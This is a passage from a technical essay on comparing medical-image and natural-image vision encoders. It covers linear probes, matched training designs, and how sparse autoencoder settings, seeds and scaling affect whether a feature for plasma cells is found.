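The choice of layer also seems to matter. Koch and colleagues ran the bone-marrow probe on ResNet50, an older network trained on ImageNet, which scored 64.1 when they used the whole network and 74.5 when they cut off its upper layers. The truncated version beat the largest DINOv2 and both tissue encoders. A probe on the last layer can therefore underestimate what a photograph-trained network computes in its earlier layers.

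### Ultrasound and X-rays

The gap is wider in fetal ultrasound. Ambsdorf, Munk and colleagues (2025) trained the encoder UltraDINO from scratch on two million Danish scans, using DINOv2's method. They tested it on Spanish scans, each showing one of six standard views of the fetus and its surroundings, in *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models*. The fine-tuned scores in the table come from training the whole encoder further with labels.

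| Encoder (mid-sized version) | Pretraining images | Frozen, linear probe (F1) | Fine-tuned (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraDINO | 2 million fetal ultrasound | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| iBOT | 1 million photographs | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million web images | 76.6 | 94.0 |
| USFM | 2 million ultrasound, various organs | 42.8 | 93.9 |
| No pretraining | none | – | 84.8 |

UltraDINO beats iBOT, which was trained with a closely related method, by about 10 points. This is a strong case for domain pretraining, because the test scans come from a different country and UltraDINO didn't start from a model trained on photographs. But USFM was also trained on ultrasound, and its probe score is about half of iBOT's. USFM learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and Ambsdorf and colleagues note that encoders trained this way often do poorly with linear probes. So the training method can matter more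 than the subject of the images.

USFM also shows why a low probe score is weak evidence that information is absent. After fine-tuning, USFM scored 93.9, within a point of UltraDINO and 9 points above a network with no pretraining. Its pretrained weights evidently held something useful that a weighted sum of the frozen embedding couldn't recover. But fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the original embedding may not have contained the information.

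*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) tested how close the pretraining images have to be to the target images. Krones pretrained small vision transformers on 100,000 images of a single kind each, fine-tuned them to find diseases in chest X-rays, and compared them with a transformer pretrained only on ImageNet. Pretraining on other chest X-rays raised the average AUC over 14 diseases from 0.778 to 0.797. On a test set of X-rays from a Hanoi hospital, it raised the average over five diseases from 0.807 to 0.905. Pretraining on chest CT, which shows the same organs, lowered the two scores to 0.757 and 0.763. Retinal scans gave little or no benefit. The bone-marrow results are partly similar. With a probe, the two encoders trained on tissue scored far below DinoBloom and about the same as the largest DINOv2, although both beat the smaller DINOv2 models.

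Krones fine-tuned every model, so his results measure how good a starting point each kind of pretraining gives, not what a frozen embedding holds. On the 14 diseases, architecture mattered about as much as the pretraining images. An ImageNet ResNet50 with no medical pretraining scored 0.803. The effect of architecture makes some published comparisons hard to use. *General vs Domain-Specific CNNs* (Abedini, Rahimi and Vaziri, 2025) reports that two ImageNet networks classified brain tumours on MRI with 93 and 85 percent accuracy, against 68 percent for a network pretrained on medical images. The three networks had different architectures, so the higher accuracy can't be attributed to pretraining on photographs.

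### How seldom SAE features match a probe

The most thorough test suggests that it is normal for a probe to score well when no single SAE feature matches it. Kantamneni and colleagues ran this test, mainly on the language model Gemma-2-9B, using the 113 text-classification tasks that Peng and colleagues reviewed. For each task, they ranked SAE features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a probe on those. The SAE probe beat an ordinary probe on the model's own vectors in 2.2 percent of tasks. They also made SAE probes one option among several and chose by validation score. This selected the SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

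Those probes could combine many features, and scores on almost all the tasks rose with the number of features. Single features varied widely in accuracy. The best one for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.943 for basketball players, 0.830 for actors, and 0.638 for questions about people's beliefs. So some concepts have a nearly perfect feature of their own, and these concepts tend to be narrow.

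A high score can also overstate what a feature represents. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC of the "living room" feature fell from 0.99 to 0.64, because it responded mostly to the English words. Another feature separated human from machine-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the machine-written texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. A plasma-cell feature could similarly depend on one laboratory's stain.

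A discussion of these results on the forum LessWrong, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, includes the objection that using one layer for every task is unfair to SAEs. A concept may have a few clean features in another layer, and using the wrong layer hurts a probe restricted to a few features more than one that can use the whole vector. The same objection applies to a search for plasma cells in DINO's last layer.

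Evidence from outside language models is thinner. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features from DINOv2 were competitive when the test images differed from the training images. On a language task, however, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe on all 256 numbers of the embedding predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the study's validation tests for these errors.

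On this evidence, DINO's lack of a plasma-cell feature would not be surprising even if a probe could detect plasma cells from its embeddings quite well. We would then need to explain why one of PLUTO's features did track them, with a correlation of 0.70. If a probe on DINO did nearly as well as a probe on PLUTO, the likely explanation would be that both models have the information but PLUTO's training concentrated it into a single direction. If the probe on DINO failed at every layer, it would be much more plausible that training on photographs doesn't produce the concept, which is Le and colleagues' stronger interpretation.

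## Choosing two models that differ only in their training images

Even if a linear probe for plasma cells failed at every layer of DINO, DINO's training on photographs might not be the reason. PLUTO's training also differed from DINO's in ways unrelated to tissue, and any of these differences could affect whether an encoder develops a plasma-cell feature. Attributing the failure to the images requires a matched pair of encoders that differ in their pretraining images and in nothing else that matters.

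### What has to be equal

At the same expansion factor, a longer embedding gives a larger dictionary and so more chances of a good match. Pathology encoders are often bigger than the natural-image models they are compared with, as Virchow is when compared with CLIP, so unequal size usually favours the domain model. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for this, because the effect of size depends on the training method. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar, 2026) tested 14 frozen encoders on classifying aerial and satellite scenes. Among them were mid-sized and large masked autoencoders (MAEs), which learn by reconstructing hidden pixels. The large MAE beat the mid-sized one by 0.4 to 3.6 points with a linear probe but lost by 1.4 to 10.1 points with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The large DINOv3, by contrast, beat the mid-sized DINOv3 with the nearest-neighbour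 classifier on all five datasets.

More images and more training steps usually make a better encoder, so a model that had more of either has an advantage. PLUTO had this advantage over DINO, and DINOv2 had it over the ultrasound encoder UltraDINO. Matching the number of images isn't enough, because ten million tiles from a thousand slides may vary much less than ten million photographs. Siméoni and colleagues used the DINOv3 recipe to train models on four different sets of web images, for 200,000 steps each. Accuracy at recognising plant and animal species ranged from 70.1 percent with unselected images to 87.0 percent with their final mixture.

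Starting weights also matter, because a feature found in a medical encoder may have come from natural images if the encoder was first trained on them. Many medical encoders start from the weights of a natural-image model to save computing, as Gokmen and Bumgardner (2025) point out in *DINO-MX*. Starting this way generally helps. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), average accuracy on a blood-cell dataset was 88.41 percent when medical pretraining began from ImageNet weights and 80.23 percent when it began from random ones.

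How much tissue each square covers depends on its size in pixels and on the magnification. If a tile 120 micrometres wide fills 224 pixels, a 16-pixel square covers 8.6 micrometres, less than one cell. If the same 224 pixels cover 480 micrometres, each square holds about eight cells, and a single plasma cell is much harder to isolate. Smaller squares therefore give an encoder an advantage on cell-level concepts. Siméoni and colleagues enlarged images to 448 pixels for DINOv2, which uses 14-pixel squares, and to 512 pixels for DINOv3, which uses 16-pixel squares, so that both models divided them into 32 by 32 squares. An encoder also has an advantage if its training images showed objects at about the same size as the test images. This is hard to equalise because photographs have no fixed magnification, but a study can at least test the domain model at a magnification it trained on. Each encoder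 should also receive images with the colour normalisation used in its own training.

### One set of images, three training objectives

The training objective can change an encoder a great deal even when the images stay the same. In *Pretext Matters*, Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026) trained small vision transformers with three objectives on 4.7 million ultrasound frames, and again on more than 5 million tiles from 9,498 tissue slides. MAE hides three quarters of an image's square patches and predicts their pixels. DINOv3, which they used without Gram anchoring, matches crops and hidden patches. I-JEPA predicts the embedding of a hidden part of the image instead of its pixels.

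They then froze the encoders and trained classifiers on top. The table gives AUC in percent for seven of the 13 tasks.

| Task | MAE | DINOv3 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue: type of lung cancer (CPTAC slides) | 77.1 | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Tissue: subtype of ovarian cancer | 73.5 | 92.0 | 55.2 |
| Tissue: subtype of breast cancer | 49.2 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Tissue: grade of prostate cancer | 81.9 | 87.0 | 64.0 |
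| Ultrasound: fatty liver | 65.9 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
| Ultrasound: thyroid tumour | 69.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Ultrasound: gallbladder lesion | 66.2 | 80.0 | 77.8 |

DINOv3 was best on all five tissue tasks and on five of the eight ultrasound tasks, and I-JEPA was best on the other three. Ivezić and colleagues attribute this difference to the spatial scale of the useful information. Fatty liver changes the texture of a whole organ, while much of a tissue diagnosis depends on details such as the shape of nuclei.

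The training objectives also differed in how interpretable the resulting attention maps were. These maps show which squares of an image the network draws most information from. Two pathologists reviewed maps from each tissue encoder without knowing which model had produced them, and both found DINOv3's the most interpretable. One of its attention heads (parallel units that each weight the squares differently) consistently highlighted nuclei and basal cells, and others highlighted dense chromatin. I-JEPA's maps were diffuse, although a head occasionally highlighted small, dense nuclei that looked like lymphocytes. The pathologists described MAE's maps as random and noisy. Comparing this MAE with a DINOv3 trained on photographs might well suggest that tissue training makes an encoder less interpretable, even though the training objective could explain the difference.

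The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Ivezić and colleagues stopped each run when its loss levelled off, which took 20 passes through the tissue tiles for MAE, 11 for I-JEPA and 125,000 steps for DINOv3. If DINOv3's listed batch size of 128 is the total, the model processed 16 million tiles, or about three passes, so longer training is unlikely to explain its lead. The five random seeds behind each score varied only the classifier, so I-JEPA's poor results on tissue could partly reflect one bad pretraining run, though a version with an added stabilising term did no better. The pathologists judged attention maps, and an encoder with readable attention may not have equally readable SAE features.

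An encoder trained only to reconstruct pixels produced the noisiest maps here, so the pixel reconstruction in PLUTO's training seems less likely to explain why PLUTO is sensitive to single cells. Hidden-square matching, which PLUTO also used and the DINO baseline did not, may be a better explanation. The combination of all the training terms could still behave differently from any one of them.

Agrawal and colleagues found a similar effect with satellite images. SatMAE and Scale-MAE are masked autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same satellite images. With a linear probe, SatMAE scored 1.2 to 8.8 points lower than an ImageNet-trained MAE on all five datasets, while Scale-MAE scored higher than the ImageNet model on four of them. Unlike SatMAE's training recipe, Scale-MAE's includes information about the scale of the image and, somewhat like PLUTO's, separate reconstruction of coarse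 structure and fine detail.

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for chest X-rays. It compares a network trained on ImageNet labels with DINOv3 to measure the effect of the objective, and with a network trained on X-ray labels to measure the effect of the domain. But DINOv3 learned from different photographs than the ImageNet network, so the first comparison changes the images as well as the objective. The study has no self-supervised X-ray model, because no public one existed for its architecture, so it can't show whether the benefit of X-ray images depends on the objective.

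### Medical images in web collections

A "natural-image" model may have learned from some medical images. This would narrow the gap between the two encoders and make a finding of no difference harder to interpret, but it wouldn't easily explain a feature that only the domain model has.

*Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) infers that DINOv2's training set probably contains "very little to no medical images". This is reasonable, because medical images look quite different from the curated collections that guided the selection of training images, but it isn't based on a count of the medical images in the set.

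It carries over less well to DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram images, grouped them by their DINOv2 embeddings, and sampled evenly across the groups to cover the visual concepts on the web, which increases the share of rare kinds of image. The coarsest level had 25,000 groups. If one of them consisted of microscope images and each group contributed equally, about 68,000 of the 1,689 million selected images would come from a microscope. It is not known whether such a group exists, and Agrawal and colleagues note that outsiders can't audit these collections. The ImageNet baseline that Le and colleagues used is safer in this respect, because ImageNet's contents are documented.

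Results for RemoteCLIP show how much overlap between training and test images can matter. RemoteCLIP is CLIP trained further on captioned satellite and aerial images, including images from two of Agrawal and colleagues' five test sets. With a linear probe, it beat CLIP by 2.5 and 4.2 points on those two sets and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on the other three.

### The web and satellite versions of DINOv3

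Siméoni and colleagues report that, apart from their training images, the two largest DINOv3 models differ only in colour normalisation and length of training. The first stage of training took a million steps on web images and 100,000 on satellite images. At 4,096 images per step, the web model processed about 4.1 billion images, while the satellite model processed about 410 million, less than one pass through its collection. The web images were also selected for variety, whereas the satellite images were a random sample. The longer training and the more varied images probably both favour the web model.

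On a benchmark of six satellite classification tasks, the web and satellite versions had nearly the same average score (81.6 and 81.1 percent), but the satellite version was better at identifying the cause of deforestation (62.3 percent against 57.9).

Agrawal and colleagues compared smaller versions, each trained to imitate its own large model, and found a much wider gap. With a linear probe, the satellite version scored lower than the web version on all five datasets, by 1.6 to 22.5 points. It did worst on small structures, trailing by 34.7 points on basketball courts, but it led by 5.9 on mountains. Agrawal and colleagues suggest the fixed resolution of its training images, 0.6 metres per pixel, may be responsible, but did not test this. In *GDD* (2026), a dataset of faked satellite images, the web version also scored higher on fakes from an unfamiliar domain (0.82 against 0.77 with one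 detection method and 0.79 against 0.64 with another).

Some of the gap comes from the choice of embedding. On one set of aerial photographs, replacing the CLS embedding with the average of the embeddings of all the squares raised the satellite version's score from 72.7 to 84.9 percent, while the web version's stayed at 95.2. Training an SAE on CLS embeddings, as Le and colleagues did, would therefore put the satellite version at a disadvantage. A fair comparison should use SAEs trained on both kinds of embedding.

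Satellite pretraining can also help. SatDINO, which applies the original DINO method to satellite images, beat DINO on every dataset by 0.1 to 1.9 points with a linear probe. No one appears to have compared SAE features within either pair of models.

### Equal training on photographs, cells and satellite images

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They trained three DINOv3 models of the same size from random weights, with the same settings and number of steps, on 10 million images each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from fluorescence microscope images of cells, and one from satellite images.

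They tested how well a weighted sum of each model's activations predicted brain recordings of people looking at photographs. All three models improved with training, but the photograph model ended with the highest score, both in early visual areas and in the prefrontal cortex. This is good evidence that the images alone can change an encoder. But the test used only photographs, which should favor the photograph model, and only one model was trained on each kind of image. Training an SAE on each of these models and testing it on cell images would come closer to answering the question about concepts than any existing comparison. The result would still not answer the question for stained tissue, which looks very different from fluorescence images.

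Continued pretraining from natural-image weights, as in DinoBloom and RemoteCLIP, takes less compute. The weights may change very little. Agrawal and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between the weights of CLIP and RemoteCLIP, where 1 means the same direction. Yet RemoteCLIP scored 10 to 16 points higher than CLIP at retrieving similar images on the three datasets it was not trained on.

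The usual version of this design lacks a control for the extra training. A better version would continue training two copies of the natural-image model for the same number of steps, one on tissue images and the other on new photographs. This would show what the tissue images add. It couldn't show whether tissue training alone produces a plasma-cell feature, because both copies start with whatever the original model learned from photographs.

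### How well the published comparisons are matched

Authors sometimes describe models as matched when they are only partly matched. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) calls its comparison fair because all the models are large vision transformers that differ in their pretraining data. But one of them, CTransPath, was trained on 15 million tissue tiles, about a tenth as many images as DINOv2, and used a different training objective. In radiology, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compares DINOv3 with BiomedParse, which was trained on medical images with labelled outlines and text descriptions.

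| Study | Pair | Architecture and size | Objective | Other differences | SAE features compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | PLUTO, DINO | same | PLUTO has three extra terms | 195 million tiles, 1.2 million photographs | yes |
| Vilars and colleagues | Virchow, CLIP (among others) | different | different | CLIP learned from captions | yes |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* | BiomedParse, DINOv3 | different | different | BiomedParse learned from labels | yes |
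| Ambsdorf and colleagues | UltraDINO, iBOT | same | closely related | 2 million scans, 1 million photographs | no |
| Koch and colleagues | DinoBloom, DINOv2 | same | similar | DinoBloom starts from DINOv2 | no |
| Siméoni and colleagues | DINOv3 satellite, DINOv3 web | same | same | a tenth of the steps, unselected images | no |
| Agrawal and colleagues | SatDINO, DINO | same | same | number of images, training details | no |
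| Raugel and colleagues | DINOv3 on photographs, cells, satellite images | same | same | none reported | no |

The studies that compare SAE features have the least well matched models. Le and colleagues' pair is the best of the three.

### The ideal experiment

A group with enough computing power could train small vision transformers from random weights, some on 10 million tissue tiles and others on 10 million photographs. The models in each comparison would have the same objective, square size, number of steps and batch size. The group would fix the magnification of the tiles in advance and test at the same magnification.

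Identical settings can still make the comparison unfair. Gokmen and Bumgardner note that the standard ways of altering training images, such as cropping and changing colours, come from work on photographs. Strong colour changes, for example, might teach a tissue encoder to ignore the stain. It would be sensible to run the experiment once with identical settings and once with settings tuned separately for each collection, using the same tuning budget for both. Training a model on each collection with each of two objectives, crop matching alone and PLUTO's full set of terms, would show whether a plasma-cell feature depends on the tissue images, the objective or both.

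Each combination needs several pretraining runs with different random seeds. Suppose that three tissue runs give best plasma-cell correlations of 0.70, 0.58 and 0.49, and three photograph runs give 0.52, 0.41 and 0.33 (all invented). A study with one run of each could find the tissue encoder well ahead, at 0.70 against 0.33, or slightly behind, at 0.49 against 0.52. Testing on more tiles wouldn't fix this, because the variation is between encoders.

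The number of runs also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If the training images made no difference, every way of dividing $2n$ runs into two groups of $n$ would be equally likely. The smallest possible one-sided p-value, when every tissue run beats every photograph run, is therefore

$$p_{\min} = 1\Big/\binom{2n}{n}$$

This is 0.5 with one run per collection, 0.05 with three and about 0.004 with five. Five runs for each combination of two collections and two objectives would produce 20 encoders.

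The experiment should also test both sets of encoders for everyday concepts, such as wheels and faces. If the photograph encoders lack tissue features only because they are worse encoders in general, they should do badly on wheels too. If each set does better on its own kind of concept, general quality can't explain the result. A third set trained on satellite images would help show whether plasma-cell features require training on tissue or only on images full of small, repeated structures. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026) runs a related test by applying the satellite version of DINOv3 to retinal images.

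## Training a separate dictionary for each model on equal terms

Even perfectly matched encoders can appear to differ because of how researchers train their SAEs. Le and colleagues used the same recipe for both PLUTO and DINO, with an expansion factor of 8 and an L1 weight of 0.004. They had tried expansion factors from 1 to 32 and L1 weights from 0.001 to 0.01, but don't explain why they chose this combination. If they chose it because it worked well on PLUTO, it may have been a poor choice for DINO.

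### The images each dictionary learns from

An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something missing from its training images. If DINO's SAE were trained on photographs and PLUTO's on tissue, DINO's dictionary would fill with features for things like dogs and cars, and its lack of a plasma-cell feature would be weak evidence about DINO itself. Both SAEs therefore need the same tissue images. Le and colleagues kept the SAE training the same for both encoders, but they took the tiles from PLUTO's training set. It would be fairer to use slides that neither encoder was trained on.

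The variety of the tiles also has a large effect. Le and colleagues trained an early SAE on PLUTO's embeddings of breast, lung and prostate slides from TCGA, a public collection of cancer slides in the standard stain. They trained later ones on 1.1 million tiles that also covered bowel and liver disease and included some stained by immunohistochemistry, which marks chosen proteins. In the table, "rarely active" means active on fewer than 0.1 percent of images.

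| Training tiles | Expansion factor | Features | Commonly active | Rarely active | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | 8 | 3,072 | 9.1% | 88.2% | 2.7% |
| Broad set | 1 | 384 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Broad set | 8 | 3,072 | 80% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Broad set | 16 | 6,144 | 62% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Broad set | 32 | 12,288 | 46% | 53% | 1.4% |

With dictionaries of the same width, the narrow set produced about 280 commonly active features and the broad set about 2,460. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the tiles, though the two sets may also have differed in size. Still, both dictionaries contained a plasma-cell feature, and the activations of these two features correlated at 0.96.

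Variety also left nearly half of the broad dictionary of little use for the comparison. Of its 3,072 features, 1,451 responded specifically to immunohistochemistry and only 374 to the standard stain, which is the only stain on the TCGA slides used for the cell counts. The share of immunohistochemistry features could be different for DINO, which was not trained on tissue and may react more strongly to colour.

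Concepts that are rare in the training images may get no feature at all. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, addressed this problem in language models with "specialised SAEs". They used 9,200 tokens (words or parts of words) of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a large web collection, then continued training a general SAE on the retrieved text. The resulting features covered more of the rare physics words than when the same SAE was trained further on unselected web text.

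For tissue, a pathologist could pick a few dozen tiles with plasma cells and retrieve similar ones to add to the training set. The retrieval shouldn't rely on PLUTO's embeddings alone, because that would favour tiles that PLUTO already groups together. Muhamed and colleagues got their best results with the help of a separate retrieval model, which would avoid this problem.

They also tested a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

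$$\tilde L_t=\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\Big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$, and a larger $t$ puts more emphasis on the worst cases. Suppose three ordinary tiles have a loss of 1 and a tile with plasma cells has a loss of 5. The usual average gives each tile a quarter of the weight in training, while $t = 1$ gives the plasma-cell tile about 95 percent. Muhamed and colleagues found that training with this loss captured more rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones. On tissue, it might also produce more features for pen marks and blurred tiles, since these are hard to reconstruct too.

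### Embedding scale and the number of active features

One L1 weight can produce very different sparsity in two encoders if their embeddings differ in scale. Suppose that all dictionary directions have length 1, and that one encoder's embeddings are $c$ times as large as another's but otherwise identical. Multiplying the activations by $c$ as well gives the loss

$$\lVert cx-W_{\text{dec}}\,cz\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert cz\rVert_1=c^2\Big(\lVert x-W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\lVert z\rVert_1\Big)$$

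The larger embeddings therefore get an effective penalty of only $\lambda/c$. In the toy example with plasma cells at 2.10 and fat at 0.20, an L1 weight of 0.5 subtracts 0.25 from each score and sets anything below that to zero, which leaves plasma cells at 1.85 and fat at zero. If the same embedding were four times as large, the scores would be 8.40 and 0.80, and both features would stay active, at 8.15 and 0.55. A small signal, such as a few plasma cells, could stay active for one encoder and be set to zero for the other just because their embeddings differ in scale.

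Le and colleagues do not mention rescaling the embeddings. They also do not report the average number of active features or the reconstruction error for either encoder, so readers cannot tell whether DINO's SAE was much sparser than PLUTO's.

Some evidence suggests that encoders react differently to the same penalty. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* varied the L1 weight from 0.1 to 100 on DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet, and trained ImageNet classifiers on the SAE activations. DINOv2 stayed accurate across a wide range of settings, while CLIP lost accuracy when the activations were very sparse. With one fixed setting, replacing the embedding with SAE activations raised CLIP's accuracy from 79.7 to 81.9 percent and lowered the ResNet's from 80.1 to 78.3 percent. The study didn't test whether scale caused these differences.

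A simple correction is to subtract each encoder's average embedding, then divide by a single number for each encoder, chosen so that both sets of embeddings have the same average squared length. This leaves the angles between the centred embeddings unchanged. Some researchers instead standardise each position in the embedding separately, which amplifies positions that hardly vary. This could bring out a faint plasma-cell signal or only add noise, so it makes sense to try both methods on both encoders.

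TopK avoids most of the scale problem because it fixes the number of active features, but using the same number for both models can still be unfair. Suppose 32 active features explain 90 percent of the variance in PLUTO's embeddings and 70 percent in DINO's (both figures are invented). DINO's SAE then discards more information, possibly including information about plasma cells. Giving DINO enough active features to reach 90 percent would fix this but make its descriptions of each tile less sparse. It is probably best to train at several values of $k$ and compare the encoders both at equal $k$ and at equal explained variance. If PLUTO leads in both comparisons, sparsity is unlikely to explain its lead.

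### Width and rarely active features

The share of active features can mislead. In the table of PLUTO's dictionaries, raising the expansion factor from 8 to 32 cut the share of features that were commonly active from 80 to 46 percent, but increased the number of such features from about 2,460 to 5,650. A wider dictionary therefore gives more candidates for a plasma-cell feature.

A wider dictionary can also break up a good feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe how one general feature in a small SAE can be replaced by several specific features in a large one. A specific feature can also take over some of the cases a general feature should cover, so that a general feature for words starting with L stays inactive on "lion". In tissue, a wide dictionary might have one feature for plasma cells in the bowel and another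 for plasma cells around tumours, and neither would correlate well with the total plasma cell count. If this happened at a smaller width in DINO than in PLUTO, a comparison at a single width would make DINO look worse.

When encoders have embeddings of different lengths, their dictionaries can't have both the same expansion factor and the same number of features. Researchers can match one or the other, run the comparison both ways, or group similar features so that every encoder has the same number of candidates.

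A study should use the same method to revive dead features for both encoders and report how many features are active on the test slides. Le and colleagues give these figures only for PLUTO. If most of DINO's 3,072 features were dead, the study in effect compared dictionaries of very different sizes. Rarely active features should stay in the search, however, because a rare cell type ought to have a rarely active feature. In a set of 1.1 million tiles, a feature active on 0.1 percent would still give a pathologist 1,100 tiles to examine, which is plenty.

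### Layers and tokens

Le and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the CLS embedding at each of PLUTO's 12 layers. In the first six layers, features mostly followed colour, and none reached a correlation of 0.5 with lymphocytes or 0.3 with any other cell type. In layer 5, the best candidate for a plasma-cell feature correlated more strongly with lymphocytes (0.45) than with plasma cells. The layer-by-layer results don't include DINO, whose best layer for tissue may not be its last.

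*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* found almost no SAE activity on DINOv2's CLS vector in the early layers, so a search of those layers has to use the vectors of single squares. Le and colleagues' tiles have a resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, so a 16-pixel square is 4 micrometres wide and one cell can extend over several squares. To compare a feature with a cell count for the whole tile, a researcher can add up the feature's activation over all the squares.

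Both encoders should get the same search. Training one dictionary for each combination of 12 layers and two kinds of vector gives 24 dictionaries per encoder, before any change in width or sparsity.

### How much depends on the random seed

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn quite different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of features were shared, and only 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

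Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to stray characters inside words. An encoder can therefore miss an interpretable feature in one run that it learns in another.

Suppose PLUTO and DINO support a plasma-cell feature equally well, and it appears in 42 percent of the SAEs trained on either. With one SAE each, there is a 24 percent chance (0.42 × 0.58) that PLUTO's has the feature and DINO's doesn't. With five SAEs for DINO, the chance that all of them miss it is 7 percent. But if the feature appears in only 10 percent of SAEs, all five will miss it 59 percent of the time. This is a concern for uncommon cells, because Paulo and Belrose found that the features with the lowest firing rates were the least likely to be shared.

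They also found that wider dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. This slightly supports the result from Le and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty and found a plasma-cell feature in both of their PLUTO dictionaries. Le and colleagues report no repeated runs for DINO.

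Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out what the unstable features are. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the model was different, the dictionary was smaller, and matching used only the dictionary directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones fired less often, and removing them worsened the reconstruction only slightly.

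Although unstable features rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same region of the embedding space in every run. Each run's SAE seems to have divided that region into a different set of directions. If plasma cells lie in a region like this, one run might have a clean plasma-cell feature while another splits the same information among several. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed the embeddings almost as well as ordinary dictionaries.

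More training data makes features more reproducible, even when it barely improves reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million language-model embeddings with a reference trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million embeddings, reconstruction was close to the reference. But for a BatchTopK SAE, the share of features that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2 percent with 5 million embeddings to 29 percent with 50 million. Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that another run would find the same features.

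Five million embeddings give about 300 per feature in a dictionary of 16,384 features, the smaller of the two sizes that Ghosh and colleagues used. Le and colleagues had about 360. Text and tissue may need different amounts of data, but most of the features in Le and colleagues' dictionary could well be specific to one training run. More data can't completely solve this problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs converge on the same features only under certain conditions, including that a single dictionary minimizes the loss and that training gets close to it.

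### Archetypal SAEs as a remedy

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, reduce the dependence on the seed by restricting where the dictionary directions can point. In an ordinary SAE a direction can point anywhere. In an archetypal SAE, each direction has to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Averaging over every embedding would take too much computing, so they first group the embeddings into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, also allows a small correction:

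$$D = WC + \Lambda,\qquad \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2\le\delta$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, $W$ holds the weights, $\Lambda$ is the correction, and $\delta$ limits the size of $\Lambda$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed.

Stability is the average cosine similarity between directions from two runs, paired one to one, so identical dictionaries score 1. The results below are for DINOv2 with 2,000 features, trained on photographs.

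| SAE | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

RA-SAE is far more stable than TopK and reconstructs activations almost as accurately. It was also better at recovering known concepts. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and checked whether single features could detect each type of object. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 94 percent for RA-SAE and 81 percent for TopK. This is encouraging, but the dictionaries had exactly as many features as there were object types, and nobody knows the right number for tissue.

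A stable dictionary can still miss a concept, and it may do so in every run. If plasma cells are too rare or too faint in DINO's embeddings to form their own cluster, no cluster centre will represent them well, and the small correction may not make up for it. A careful comparison would therefore use archetypal SAEs alongside several ordinary ones. Another option is to train one joint dictionary on both encoders, which removes the need to match separate runs but introduces its own biases.

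### The best of thousands of features

Even when no feature is related to plasma cells, the best of several thousand will correlate with the count to some extent. With $N$ independent samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The largest of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. The largest correlation by chance alone is therefore about

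$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N}}$$

| Independent samples | 3,072 features | 20,480 features |
|---|---|---|
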